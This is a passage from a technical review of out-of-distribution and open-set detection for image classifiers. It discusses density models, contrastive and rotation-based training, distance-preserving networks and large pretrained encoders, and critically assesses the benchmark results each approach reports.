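In the plain network, the whole gain came from the codes. Yoshihashi and colleagues conclude that a reconstruction loss isn't enough on natural photographs and that the detector has to use the codes directly. Their DenseNet results don't fit this conclusion, because the logits alone gave almost the whole gain.

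Two of the four sets of unknown images also contain artificial noise from a faulty resizing step, as Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) later described in *CSI*. They built a detector that uses no neural network and only measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. It reached an AUROC of 0.957 on the resized LSUN images and 0.905 on the resized ImageNet images, but only 0.441 and 0.528 when they resized the images properly. A network that preserves low-level detail could therefore do well on the flawed images without recognising anything new in them.

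In *Open-Set Recognition with Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, Cao, Luo and Klabjan (2020) object that CROSR learns its logits and codes separately. Their network uses the same features to rebuild the image and to group images by class, and they report an average F1 gain of 29.5% over CROSR. However, they chose the detection threshold on a validation set that included the unknown classes. They also found that a simple distance to the nearest class centre beat CROSR's more elaborate scoring rule, so some of the gain came from the score rather than the features.

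Garrepalli and colleagues' hybrid network had a similar problem on the six-four split, where reconstruction helped the oracle far more than it helped max logit.

### Density estimation in OpenHybrid

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition*, replace the decoder with a model of how common each feature vector is among the known images. Their method, OpenHybrid, sends the encoder's 512 features both to a classifier and to a flow, an invertible network D that maps the features to a simple bell-shaped distribution. If u = D(z), the density of z is given by

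log p(z) = log N(u) + log |det(∂u/∂z)|

where N is the bell-shaped density and the last term corrects for how much D stretches or squeezes the space around z. Training minimises the classification loss minus log p(z), and the anomaly score is −log p(z).

Unlike a reconstruction loss, this loss doesn't directly reward the encoder for keeping information. If the encoder halves every difference between feature vectors and the flow adapts, the density becomes 2⁵¹² times higher, although the features contain no new information. The classification loss keeps the classes apart but doesn't make the encoder keep other details. The benefit may instead come from arranging the features of known images in a shape that the flow can model accurately.

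Zhang and colleagues tested whether the encoder needs to be trained jointly with the flow. They trained it as an ordinary classifier, froze it and then fitted the flow. On the six-four split this gave an F-score of 0.791, compared with 0.865 for joint training. The result supports joint training, but an F-score depends on the threshold, and they used the same threshold setting for both versions, which may suit one better than the other.

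OpenHybrid's AUROC on the six-four split was 0.950, against 0.883 for CROSR and 0.677 for max softmax in the same table. (In a 2021 lecture, Dietterich gives 0.883 as OpenHybrid's score, but that is CROSR's score.) The softmax baseline used a short training recipe. With better training, a plain classifier later reached 0.936, which removed most of OpenHybrid's apparent advantage.

The results show that a density model needs suitable features. A competing method that applied a flow directly to pixels scored 0.583 on the same split. Flows trained on CIFAR-10 pixels are known to give photographs of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images, but OpenHybrid separated the two with an AUROC of 0.998.

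### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to recognise altered copies of the same image. The standard version, SimCLR, makes two copies of each training image by random cropping, flipping and changes of colour. The loss for one copy with features z, whose partner has features z⁺, is

L = −log [exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(z, z′)/τ)]

Here s is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, and τ is a temperature that controls how much differences in similarity affect the loss. The sum covers the partner and the copies of all the other images in the batch.

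Suppose τ = 0.5, the partner has a similarity of 0.9, and two other images have similarities of 0.1 and 0. The loss is 0.31. If the image at 0.1 rises to 0.8, the loss rises to 0.69. Training therefore pushes different images apart even if they belong to the same class.

To tell one mayfly photograph from another, the encoder has to keep details that a classifier could ignore. But it also learns to ignore whatever the random changes alter. If the copies often differ in colour, colour is less reliable for matching them, and the encoder may lose a colour difference that would have revealed a new species.

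*Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the benefit of contrastive training with points that have two coordinates. The first coordinate separates two known classes, and the second is needed to recognise the novel points. A network trained only to classify the known classes detected the novel points with an AUROC of 0.67. Adding the contrastive loss raised the AUROC to 1.00, because the features then depended on both coordinates.

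For photographs, Winkens and colleagues trained one encoder with both losses, fitted a Gaussian to each known class and used the density as the score. With CIFAR-10 known and CIFAR-100 novel, the AUROC was 0.929, according to Dietterich. It was 0.813 without contrastive training and label smoothing. Label smoothing trains the network to give the correct class slightly less than full probability, which makes the clusters tighter. Because the comparison removes both at once, it doesn't show how much contrastive training contributed. In a separate plot for individual CIFAR-100 classes, they report that contrastive training helped most with classes similar to the known ones, such as leopards, which resemble CIFAR-10's cats and dogs.

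The results are less favourable in the reverse test, with CIFAR-100 known and CIFAR-10 novel. *Ranking Info Noise Contrastive Estimation* (2022) lists two AUROCs for this method, 0.783 and 0.742, the second an average over five runs. In 2026, Kim and Yoon's plain ResNet-18 reached 0.792 with max logit on the same pair of datasets.

*Contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) reports that contrastive features vary strongly along several directions, which can help or harm detection depending on how the score uses them. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) found that nearest-neighbour detection on contrastive features usually worked better when training used class labels.

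### Rotated copies as different images

In CSI, Tack and colleagues use rotated training images as substitutes for novel ones, so the method needs no outside data. They rotate each image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treat the results as different images, which the contrastive loss pushes away from the original. The network is also trained to predict the rotation. This requires features that capture which way up objects normally are, and predicting the class label may not require those features.

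The basic score for an image is the length of its feature vector times its cosine similarity to the nearest training image. The full score sums these values over all four rotations and also includes the rotation classifier's output.

Tack and colleagues tested each part by treating one CIFAR-10 class as known and the other nine as novel, and averaged the results over the ten choices of known class.

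| Training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0.879 |
| SimCLR, rotated copies treated as the same image | 0.765 |
| Rotation prediction only | 0.886 |
| SimCLR, rotated copies treated as different images | 0.916 |
| Full CSI | 0.943 |

Training the network to ignore rotation made detection much worse, and training it to notice rotation made detection better. But a linear classifier trained on the features recognised the ten CIFAR-10 classes about as well with CSI (90.2%) as with SimCLR (90.5%), so the extra information helped to detect novel images but not to tell the known classes apart.

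Each row of the table uses its own score, so the 0.064 gain from SimCLR to CSI isn't entirely due to the features. With only the basic score, the CSI network reached 0.913. About half of the gain therefore came from changing the features and half from the more elaborate score.

Similar classes remained difficult. CSI detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.670 when cats were the known class, though it detected cats with an AUROC of 0.903 when dogs were known.

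Tack and colleagues also trained a version of CSI with class labels on all of CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-100. The AUROC of max softmax was 0.858 after ordinary training, 0.886 with a contrastive loss that uses the labels, and 0.905 with CSI. Averaging CSI's predictions over four rotations raised it to 0.922 but took four times as long. The first three results use the same score, so the differences between them come from training. But CSI also raised accuracy on the known classes from 93.0% to 94.8%, so part of its gain in AUROC may come from better training in general. In Kim and Yoon's comparison, a plain ResNet-18 reached 0.887 on this pair of datasets with the nearest-neighbour score.

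CSI is also hard to use. The Oregon State group found it "very sensitive to hyperparameters" and slow to train, although Dietterich saw some promise in it. Tack and colleagues trained the version without labels for 1,000 epochs. The best alteration also depends on the data. When the known images were textures, which look much the same when rotated, rotation made detection worse and adding noise improved it.

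### Where contrastive training puts novel images

Contrastive training may not push novel images away. Tack and colleagues trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 without labels and compared its features for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. The known images had longer feature vectors, and the difference grew as training continued. In a t-SNE plot, the novel images were near the centre while the known ones spread outward. The measured lengths agree with the plot, which would be weak evidence on its own.

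This is surprising because the loss uses only the angles between feature vectors, not their lengths. Tack and colleagues suspect that lengthening the vectors is an easy way to make two copies of an image more similar. For example, if the copies are 2 units apart, on either side of a point 5 units from the origin, the cosine between them is 0.92. If both move outward until that point is 10 units from the origin, and they stay 2 units apart, the cosine rises to 0.98.

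Training applies this pressure only to the known images, so their features move away from the origin while those of novel images stay closer to it. Dietterich and Guyer describe the same pattern in ordinary classifiers. In the tests with one known class, the length of the feature vector alone gave an AUROC of 0.927, close to the 0.933 from length and similarity together. Contrastive training can therefore improve detection by strengthening the network's response to known images, without teaching it to represent novel ones.

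### Distance-preserving networks

A different approach limits how far the encoder may stretch or shrink the distance between any two inputs:

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

The lower limit is meant to prevent feature collapse, since different inputs can't have the same features if L₁ is above zero. The upper limit keeps a small change to the image from causing a large change in the features. Unlike a second training task, the lower limit applies to inputs that never appear in training. If a two-feature insect network satisfies the lower limit, and a novel insect differs from a mayfly only by a stripe of b = 5, the novel insect's features must be at least 5L₁ away from the mayfly's.

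Three methods from 2020 and 2021 use this idea. DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) learns a centre for each class and scores an image by its distance to the nearest one. During training, it penalises the network if its output changes too much or too little when the input changes. SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) keeps the ordinary classifier and, after training, fits a separate Gaussian to each class's features.

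SNGP and DDU control distances by spectral normalisation, which limits the most that a weight matrix can stretch any vector. If a matrix stretches one direction by 4 and shrinks another to 0.5, dividing the matrix by 4 gives factors of 1 and 0.125. This step alone makes the shrinking worse. The lower limit comes from residual connections, which add a block's input to its output:

h(x) = x + g(x)

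If g multiplies distances by at most α, and α is below 1, the whole block multiplies them by at least 1 − α and at most 1 + α.

The guarantee weakens as blocks are added. With ten blocks and α = 0.5, the network could satisfy the limits yet shrink one distance to a thousandth of its size and stretch another 58-fold, which is close to collapse in practice. The guarantee also fails where a network reduces the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and any continuous encoder that maps all possible images to 512 features must give some different images the same features. The lower limit could still hold for realistic images, which occupy only a small part of pixel space, but residual connections don't guarantee this.

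A more basic objection is that distance in pixels is a poor measure of difference in meaning. A 32-by-32-pixel image might show alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide. Moving the pattern sideways by one pixel changes all 1,024 pixels, a distance of 32, but the picture still shows the same thing. A small mark that identifies a new species might change only 16 pixels, a distance of 4. With limits of L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = 2, the encoder must place the shifted pattern at least 16 units from the original in feature space and the new species at most 8 units away, even though the new species is the more important change.

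In a related point, Dietterich says that density should be estimated in a learned space where images with similar contents are close together, not in pixel space. Loose limits let the encoder learn such a space but do less to prevent collapse.

Any improvement in detection is also hard to attribute to the limits, because DUQ, SNGP and DDU all change the score too. DDU's score, for example, is close to the Mahalanobis distance with a separate covariance matrix for each class. A fair test has to compare networks trained with and without the limits, using the same training recipe and the same score for both.

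### Discouraging features that species share

Closely related species have many features in common, so a new species can activate most of the features of a known one. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* tries to reduce this overlap by making the encoder discard information. The network has one classifier for species and others for broader groups such as genus and family. The loss for the encoder is

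L = L_species − λ Σ L_group

Training adjusts the group classifiers to reduce their errors and the encoder to increase those errors. This is meant to make the encoder rely less on features common to a whole genus and more on those specific to one species.

The researchers tested this on photographs of birds and insects, treating 745 bird species and 1,501 insect species as known. They graded each novel species by the number of steps up the biological classification to the nearest group it shares with a known species, from one (the most similar) to seven. All the networks were ResNet-50s trained from scratch for 100 epochs, so the comparison is fairer than one between methods with different training recipes. The table shows max logit's AUROC for novel species one step away. "Encouraging" means that the encoder was trained to help the group classifiers.

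| Training | Birds | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Species labels only | 0.680 | 0.753 |
| Encouraging group features | 0.693 | 0.766 |
| Discouraging group features | 0.699 | 0.766 |

The gains are small, and discouraging and encouraging group features raised the AUROC by nearly the same amount. The researchers also measured the distances between the average features of novel and known bird species. Discouraging group features moved the most similar novel species away from their known relatives, as intended, while encouraging them moved these species closer. Moving novel images away therefore can't fully explain the gains.

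Discouraging group features helped more clearly with the nearest-neighbour score and groups of five networks, raising the AUROC from 0.641 to 0.678 for birds and from 0.726 to 0.764 for insects. But these scores were still below max logit's on the same networks, and the method consistently made less similar organisms harder to detect. Setting λ too high also reduced accuracy on the known species, and detection then got worse too.

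The best score depended on how similar the novel species were to the known ones. Max logit worked best for close relatives, but disagreement between five separately trained networks worked better for the most distant organisms. The nearest-neighbour score was the worst of the three at both extremes. Plants and fungi, seven steps away, were harder to detect than other animals, six steps away, possibly because plants often appear in the background of the training photographs.

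Using more detailed labels was a simpler way to improve detection. Networks trained to name the species detected novel birds better than networks trained to name only the genus, family or order, even when the novel birds belonged to a different family from all the known ones. This is consistent with Dietterich and Guyer's finding that training on auxiliary classes helps.

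## Features from large pretrained models

Networks trained on more classes, or on more detailed ones, tend to detect novel classes better. Large pretrained encoders have much broader training still, because they learn from millions of varied images before anyone chooses the known classes. In the earlier insect example, an encoder that had learned about stripes from other photographs might record the orange stripe even though no known species has one.

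### Pretrained vision transformers in 2021

In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories, and fine-tuned all of their weights on CIFAR-100. They used CIFAR-10 as the novel classes. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.955, and 0.962 with a transformer that has a ResNet as its first stage. The best earlier result they cite was about 0.85. When they tried a version of the task by eye, they scored about 0.96.

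Pretraining didn't help every architecture equally. A large ResNet pretrained on the same categories reached only 0.901, compared with 0.955 for the transformer, although the ResNet classified the known images slightly more accurately.

Training a small classifier on the transformer's features with one labelled image per novel class raised the AUROC to 0.987, and using ten per class raised it to 0.995. This classifier is a kind of oracle detector, so its high AUROC means the features already held nearly all the information needed to separate the two datasets.

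### Frozen encoders on the six-four split

Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025), in *Open Horizons*, ran the six-four CIFAR-10 test on three pretrained encoders. They froze each encoder's weights and trained only a linear classifier for the six known classes. The table shows the AUROCs. ConvNeXt-Tiny is a newer convolutional network than the ResNet-50, which was pretrained on ImageNet.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CLIP |
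|---|---|---|---|
| Max softmax | 0.601 | 0.657 | 0.845 |
| Energy | 0.646 | 0.706 | 0.875 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.481 | 0.491 | 0.877 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.526 | 0.509 | 0.880 |

CLIP was far better than the other two with every score. But it differs from them in architecture, training data and its use of captions, so the test doesn't show which of these mattered. CLIP's results also show that scores with almost the same AUROC can have quite different false alarm rates. The energy and Mahalanobis scores are nearly equal in AUROC, but when each detects 95% of novel images, energy flags 38% of known images and the Mahalanobis distance flags 52%.

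Even CLIP's best score is no higher than the 0.883 that Dietterich and Guyer obtained with a DenseNet trained from scratch on the six known classes. Vaze and colleagues' small network reached 0.936, and *SphOR* (2025) reports an average of 0.945 over five trials with another small convolutional network. Broad pretraining therefore does not guarantee better detection than a good training recipe on a small dataset.

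The comparison has two weaknesses. Bhatti and colleagues used a single draw, with the first six CIFAR-10 classes as known and frogs, horses, ships and trucks as novel. That draw requires separating trucks from automobiles, which is hard, while the other results are averages over several draws. The images are also much smaller than those the encoders were trained on. The paper gives the ResNet-50's input as 32 by 32 pixels. A ResNet-50 halves the width of its input five times, so such an image would shrink to a single position by the last layer. This might explain why the ResNet-50 did so badly.

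### Other domains and novel classes within a domain

CIFAR-10 mixes animals and vehicles, but many practical classifiers handle only one kind of image. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues tested eight datasets that each contain one kind, including colon tissue, satellite images and food photographs. They held out about a third of the classes in each dataset and also tested images from different domains. One of their encoders was a small version of DINOv2, which learned from a large collection of unlabeled images.

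With DINOv2 frozen, the Mahalanobis distance detected images from other domains almost perfectly. A threshold that caught 95% of them also flagged an average of 1.1% of known images. At the same detection rate for novel classes in the same domain, it flagged 81% of known images. Colon tissue was the most extreme case, with 0.35% of known images flagged when detecting other domains and 100% when detecting novel tissue types.

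The success on other domains fits the domain feature collapse theorem, which concerns classifiers trained on only one domain, because DINOv2 was trained on many. But knowing that an image shows tissue doesn't help to detect a new type of tissue. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to detect new tissue types to a lack of class structure in self-supervised features. The evidence doesn't establish this, because an oracle detector might find differences between tissue types that the Mahalanobis distance misses.

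### Teacher-guided training

Yang and colleagues then tried to combine DINOv2's knowledge of domains with a classifier's knowledge of classes. Their method, teacher-guided training, uses frozen DINOv2 as a teacher for a second network, the student:

1. Compute the teacher's features u(x) for every training image, their overall mean μ, and the mean for each known class.
2. Subtract μ from u(x) and remove the directions in which the class means differ. Call the remainder r(x).
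3. Train the student to classify the images and also to predict r(x) from its own features z.

The loss is

L = classification loss + λ · (1 − cos(h(z), r(x)))

where h is a small extra network that makes the prediction, and λ is 1 in the main experiments. After training, the teacher and h are no longer needed, so the detector runs as fast as an ordinary one.

Suppose the teacher has two features. One separates mayflies from stoneflies, with class means of 1 and −1, and the other records the lighting, with a mean of 0 for both classes. An image with features (0.9, 0.4) then has a remainder of (0, 0.4). The student has to keep information about lighting even though the class label doesn't depend on it.

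Like other second tasks, this one directly preserves only properties that vary among the training images. It could help with the orange stripe only if the other details the student keeps also respond to the stripe.

The table shows the average percentage of known images that the Mahalanobis distance flags at 95% detection. The ResNet-50 started from ImageNet weights.

| Network and training | Other domains | Novel classes, same domain |
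|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 25.6 | 70.1 |
| ResNet-50, teacher-guided | 13.9 | 59.1 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 22.3 | 68.3 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned and teacher-guided | 21.5 | 64.2 |
| DINOv2, frozen | 1.1 | 81.2 |

Teacher guidance helped the ResNet-50 in both tests. The gain on novel classes depended on the score, and with nearest neighbours the rate fell only from 70.3% to 68.4%. Accuracy on the known classes stayed about the same or improved on seven of the eight datasets, but fell by 4 percentage points on yoga poses. The method helped DINOv2 less, probably because the student and the teacher started with much the same features.

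The student's features also varied in more directions, as intended. The effective number of directions rose from 5 to 12 for colon tissue, and it rose on every other dataset except photographs of waste, where it fell from 79 to 65. The detector still flags 59% of known images, which is far too many for practical use.

### Larger and newer encoders

Li and colleagues' tests suggest that novel-class detection improves slowly with model size. They compared twelve models of different sizes, up to the largest DINOv2, on ImageNet classes and similar novel ones. The best of six detectors always scored below a linear oracle on the same features. As in their smaller networks, irrelevant features explained much of the gap.

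More recent results are better. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested three sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, with frozen encoders and no class labels. Their main score is the Mahalanobis distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the known images, which is the d₀ that the relative distance subtracts. The table gives the AUROC of this score. The known classes in the last two columns are 200 ImageNet classes.

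| Encoder | CIFAR-10 known, CIFAR-100 novel | Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| DINOv3 base | 0.923 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| DINOv3 large | 0.970 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

Similar novel classes clearly became easier to detect as the encoder grew. Street numbers were an exception, as their AUROC fell slightly from 0.997 to 0.983 when CIFAR-10 was the known dataset. But under the normal-curve assumptions used earlier, a detector with an AUROC of 0.970 that catches 95% of novel images still flags about 16% of known ones, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.865 flags about 53%.

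Barkley and colleagues also tried a more elaborate detector that trains a small diffusion model on the features and measures how typical each image is of its surroundings. On the ImageNet tests, the average gap between the two detectors shrank from 0.093 with the small encoder to 0.005 with the large one. They conclude that the choice of detector matters less as encoders improve. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' result, because two detectors can perform similarly and still miss information that an oracle would find.

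*Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (Marković, Heins and colleagues, 2026) used a still larger DINOv3. With CIFAR-10 known and CIFAR-100 novel, an ordinary linear classifier on the frozen features had an FPR95 of only 3.7% using max softmax. The paper's own method reduced this to 1.6%. It estimates how uncertain the classifier's weights are and shrinks the logits of images whose features point in directions that the known images provide little information about.

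The same features did much worse when the known classes were CIFAR-100 and the OOD images were street numbers, with rates of 27.6% and 17.9%. A likely reason is that max softmax also falls when a known image could belong to several of the 100 classes. Similarity can't explain the result, because street numbers look nothing like the known classes.

How the encoder was trained also affects which score works best. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on convolutional networks trained from scratch and on fine-tuned vision transformers. For the convolutional networks, energy and max logit were among the best scores on the OOD datasets most similar to the known images. For the transformers, the best scores often measured how much of an image's feature vector lies outside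 the main directions of the known images' features, as ViM does.

The transformers were also much further from neural collapse, so more information may have remained in those other directions. However, the models compared differed in both architecture and pretraining, and the OOD images came from other datasets rather than from held-out classes.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used eight measurements of collapse, and no OOD images, to partly predict which scores would work. A predictor fitted to one family of convolutional networks chose good scores for another family, but it did no better than a random shortlist of the same length on ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers.

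### Fine-tuning on the known classes

Fine-tuning on the known classes makes some novel images easier to detect and others harder. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning DINOv2 on tissue images lowered its false alarm rate from 81% to 68% for novel tissue types, but raised it from 1% to 22% for images from other domains. The network learned to separate tissue types, which helped it detect new ones, but it lost some of the features that distinguish tissue from other images.

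Other results fit this pattern. Fort and colleagues plotted one novel class, automobiles, alongside two known ones, sunflowers and turtles. The pretrained transformer already separated the three classes, but automobiles got clearly higher Mahalanobis distances only after fine-tuning. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports the opposite effect on less similar images. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet made detection worse on three of four OOD datasets (one of plants and animals, one of textures and two of scenes).

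The length of fine-tuning may also matter. Marković and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv3 on ImageNet and regularly tested how well it detected drawings and other unusual renderings of the known classes. AUROC rose at first, then fell by 0.03 to 0.07 from its peak, while accuracy on the same images held steady or kept improving. Because these images show known classes, the result is only suggestive about novel ones.

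Fine-tuning may help less with newer encoders. Barkley and colleagues' diffusion-based detector scored 0.943 with a frozen DINOv3, while Fort and colleagues' fine-tuned transformers scored 0.955 and 0.962 on the same test. Because the encoders differ, a fairer comparison would use the same DINOv3 before and after fine-tuning.

### Classes that appeared in pretraining

In these tests, a frog or a truck is novel only because the labelled training data leave it out. ImageNet-21k has categories for both, and CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, which almost certainly include many frogs and trucks. Fort and colleagues gave CLIP the names of the CIFAR-10 classes, without any example images, and it separated those classes from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.948. CLIP could use the names only because it had already learned what they refer to.

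Some users don't need an encoder that has never seen the novel classes. A factory that wants to reject photographs of trucks can use one that saw trucks during pretraining. But an ecologist looking for undescribed species needs to know how the encoder handles something it has never seen, and tests with frogs and trucks may overstate how well it does this.

It is hard to say how large this effect is. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) tests it directly by comparing a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet with one trained without the classes that would later be novel, such as desks. The two networks did about equally well at sorting unlabelled office objects into known and new categories. This is encouraging, but the test covers one small dataset, and the second network could still learn from closely related objects, much as in auxiliary-class training.

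Fort and colleagues also compared pretraining with and without labels. Among transformers with similar accuracy on CIFAR-100, the one pretrained with labels reached 0.931 and the one pretrained without them 0.888. Labels for the novel classes could explain part of this gap, but labels may also improve the features in general. Overlap between the pretraining classes and the novel classes does not guarantee detection. Standard ImageNet has classes for frogs, ships and trucks, yet Bhatti and colleagues' ImageNet ResNet-50 barely detected them as novel.

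Overlap with the labelled training data has the opposite effect, because it makes a supposedly novel class look familiar, as with the memos in Balachandran's document test. Removing the class from the labelled data fixes this but doesn't remove it from the pretraining data.

A fair test would pretrain two encoders on the same total number of images, one with images of the novel classes and one without, and compare them using the same score and several draws of known classes. This is expensive, and excluding the novel classes from internet-scale data is difficult, since a truck can appear in the background of a photograph of something else.

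An easier option is to choose novel classes that pretraining is unlikely to have included. The insect benchmark with 59 species that are probably new to science nearly does this. Yang and colleagues added chest X-rays for a similar reason, as a domain outside DINOv2's pretraining data.

### Distances between novel classes

Category discovery is the problem of grouping unlabelled images into classes that nobody has defined in advance, much as an ecologist might sort unfamiliar insects into species. Dietterich found that distances between novel points in the features of supervised classifiers weren't useful for this. Sun (2023), in *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world*, treats category discovery as the step after OOD detection, and illustrates how the choice of known classes can change the grouping of novel ones.

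Self-supervised encoders look promising for separating novel classes from known ones because they don't learn features for one fixed list of classes. Marković and colleagues trained linear classifiers on frozen DINOv3 features to recognise 196 types of car, and accuracy ranged from 88% to 93% depending on the method. DINOv3 learned without class labels, so its features hold much information about fine distinctions it wasn't trained to make. Harun and colleagues' comparison of encoder and projector features suggests that training for a narrow set of known classes can remove such information.

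A linear classifier is trained on labels, though, and distances alone may be much less useful. Suppose two new beetle species differ by 3 in one of 100 independent features, and every feature has a variance of 1 within each species. With enough labels, a classifier can learn to use that feature and identify about 93% of the beetles correctly. The squared distance between two beetles averages 200 if they belong to the same species and 209 if they don't, with a standard deviation of about 29 in both cases. A random pair from different species is therefore farther apart than a random pair from the same species only about 59% of the time.

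Some evidence suggests that distances are more meaningful in DINOv2's features than in CLIP's. The 2025 paper on mixtures of experts plots 11 closely related ImageNet classes from three broader groups, and DINOv2 separates them more clearly than CLIP. But a two-dimensional plot can exaggerate clusters, and the paper also shows classes that the encoders separate poorly. Yang and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because if frozen DINOv2 features place a new type of tissue among the known types, grouping images by distance would probably mix the new type with the known ones.
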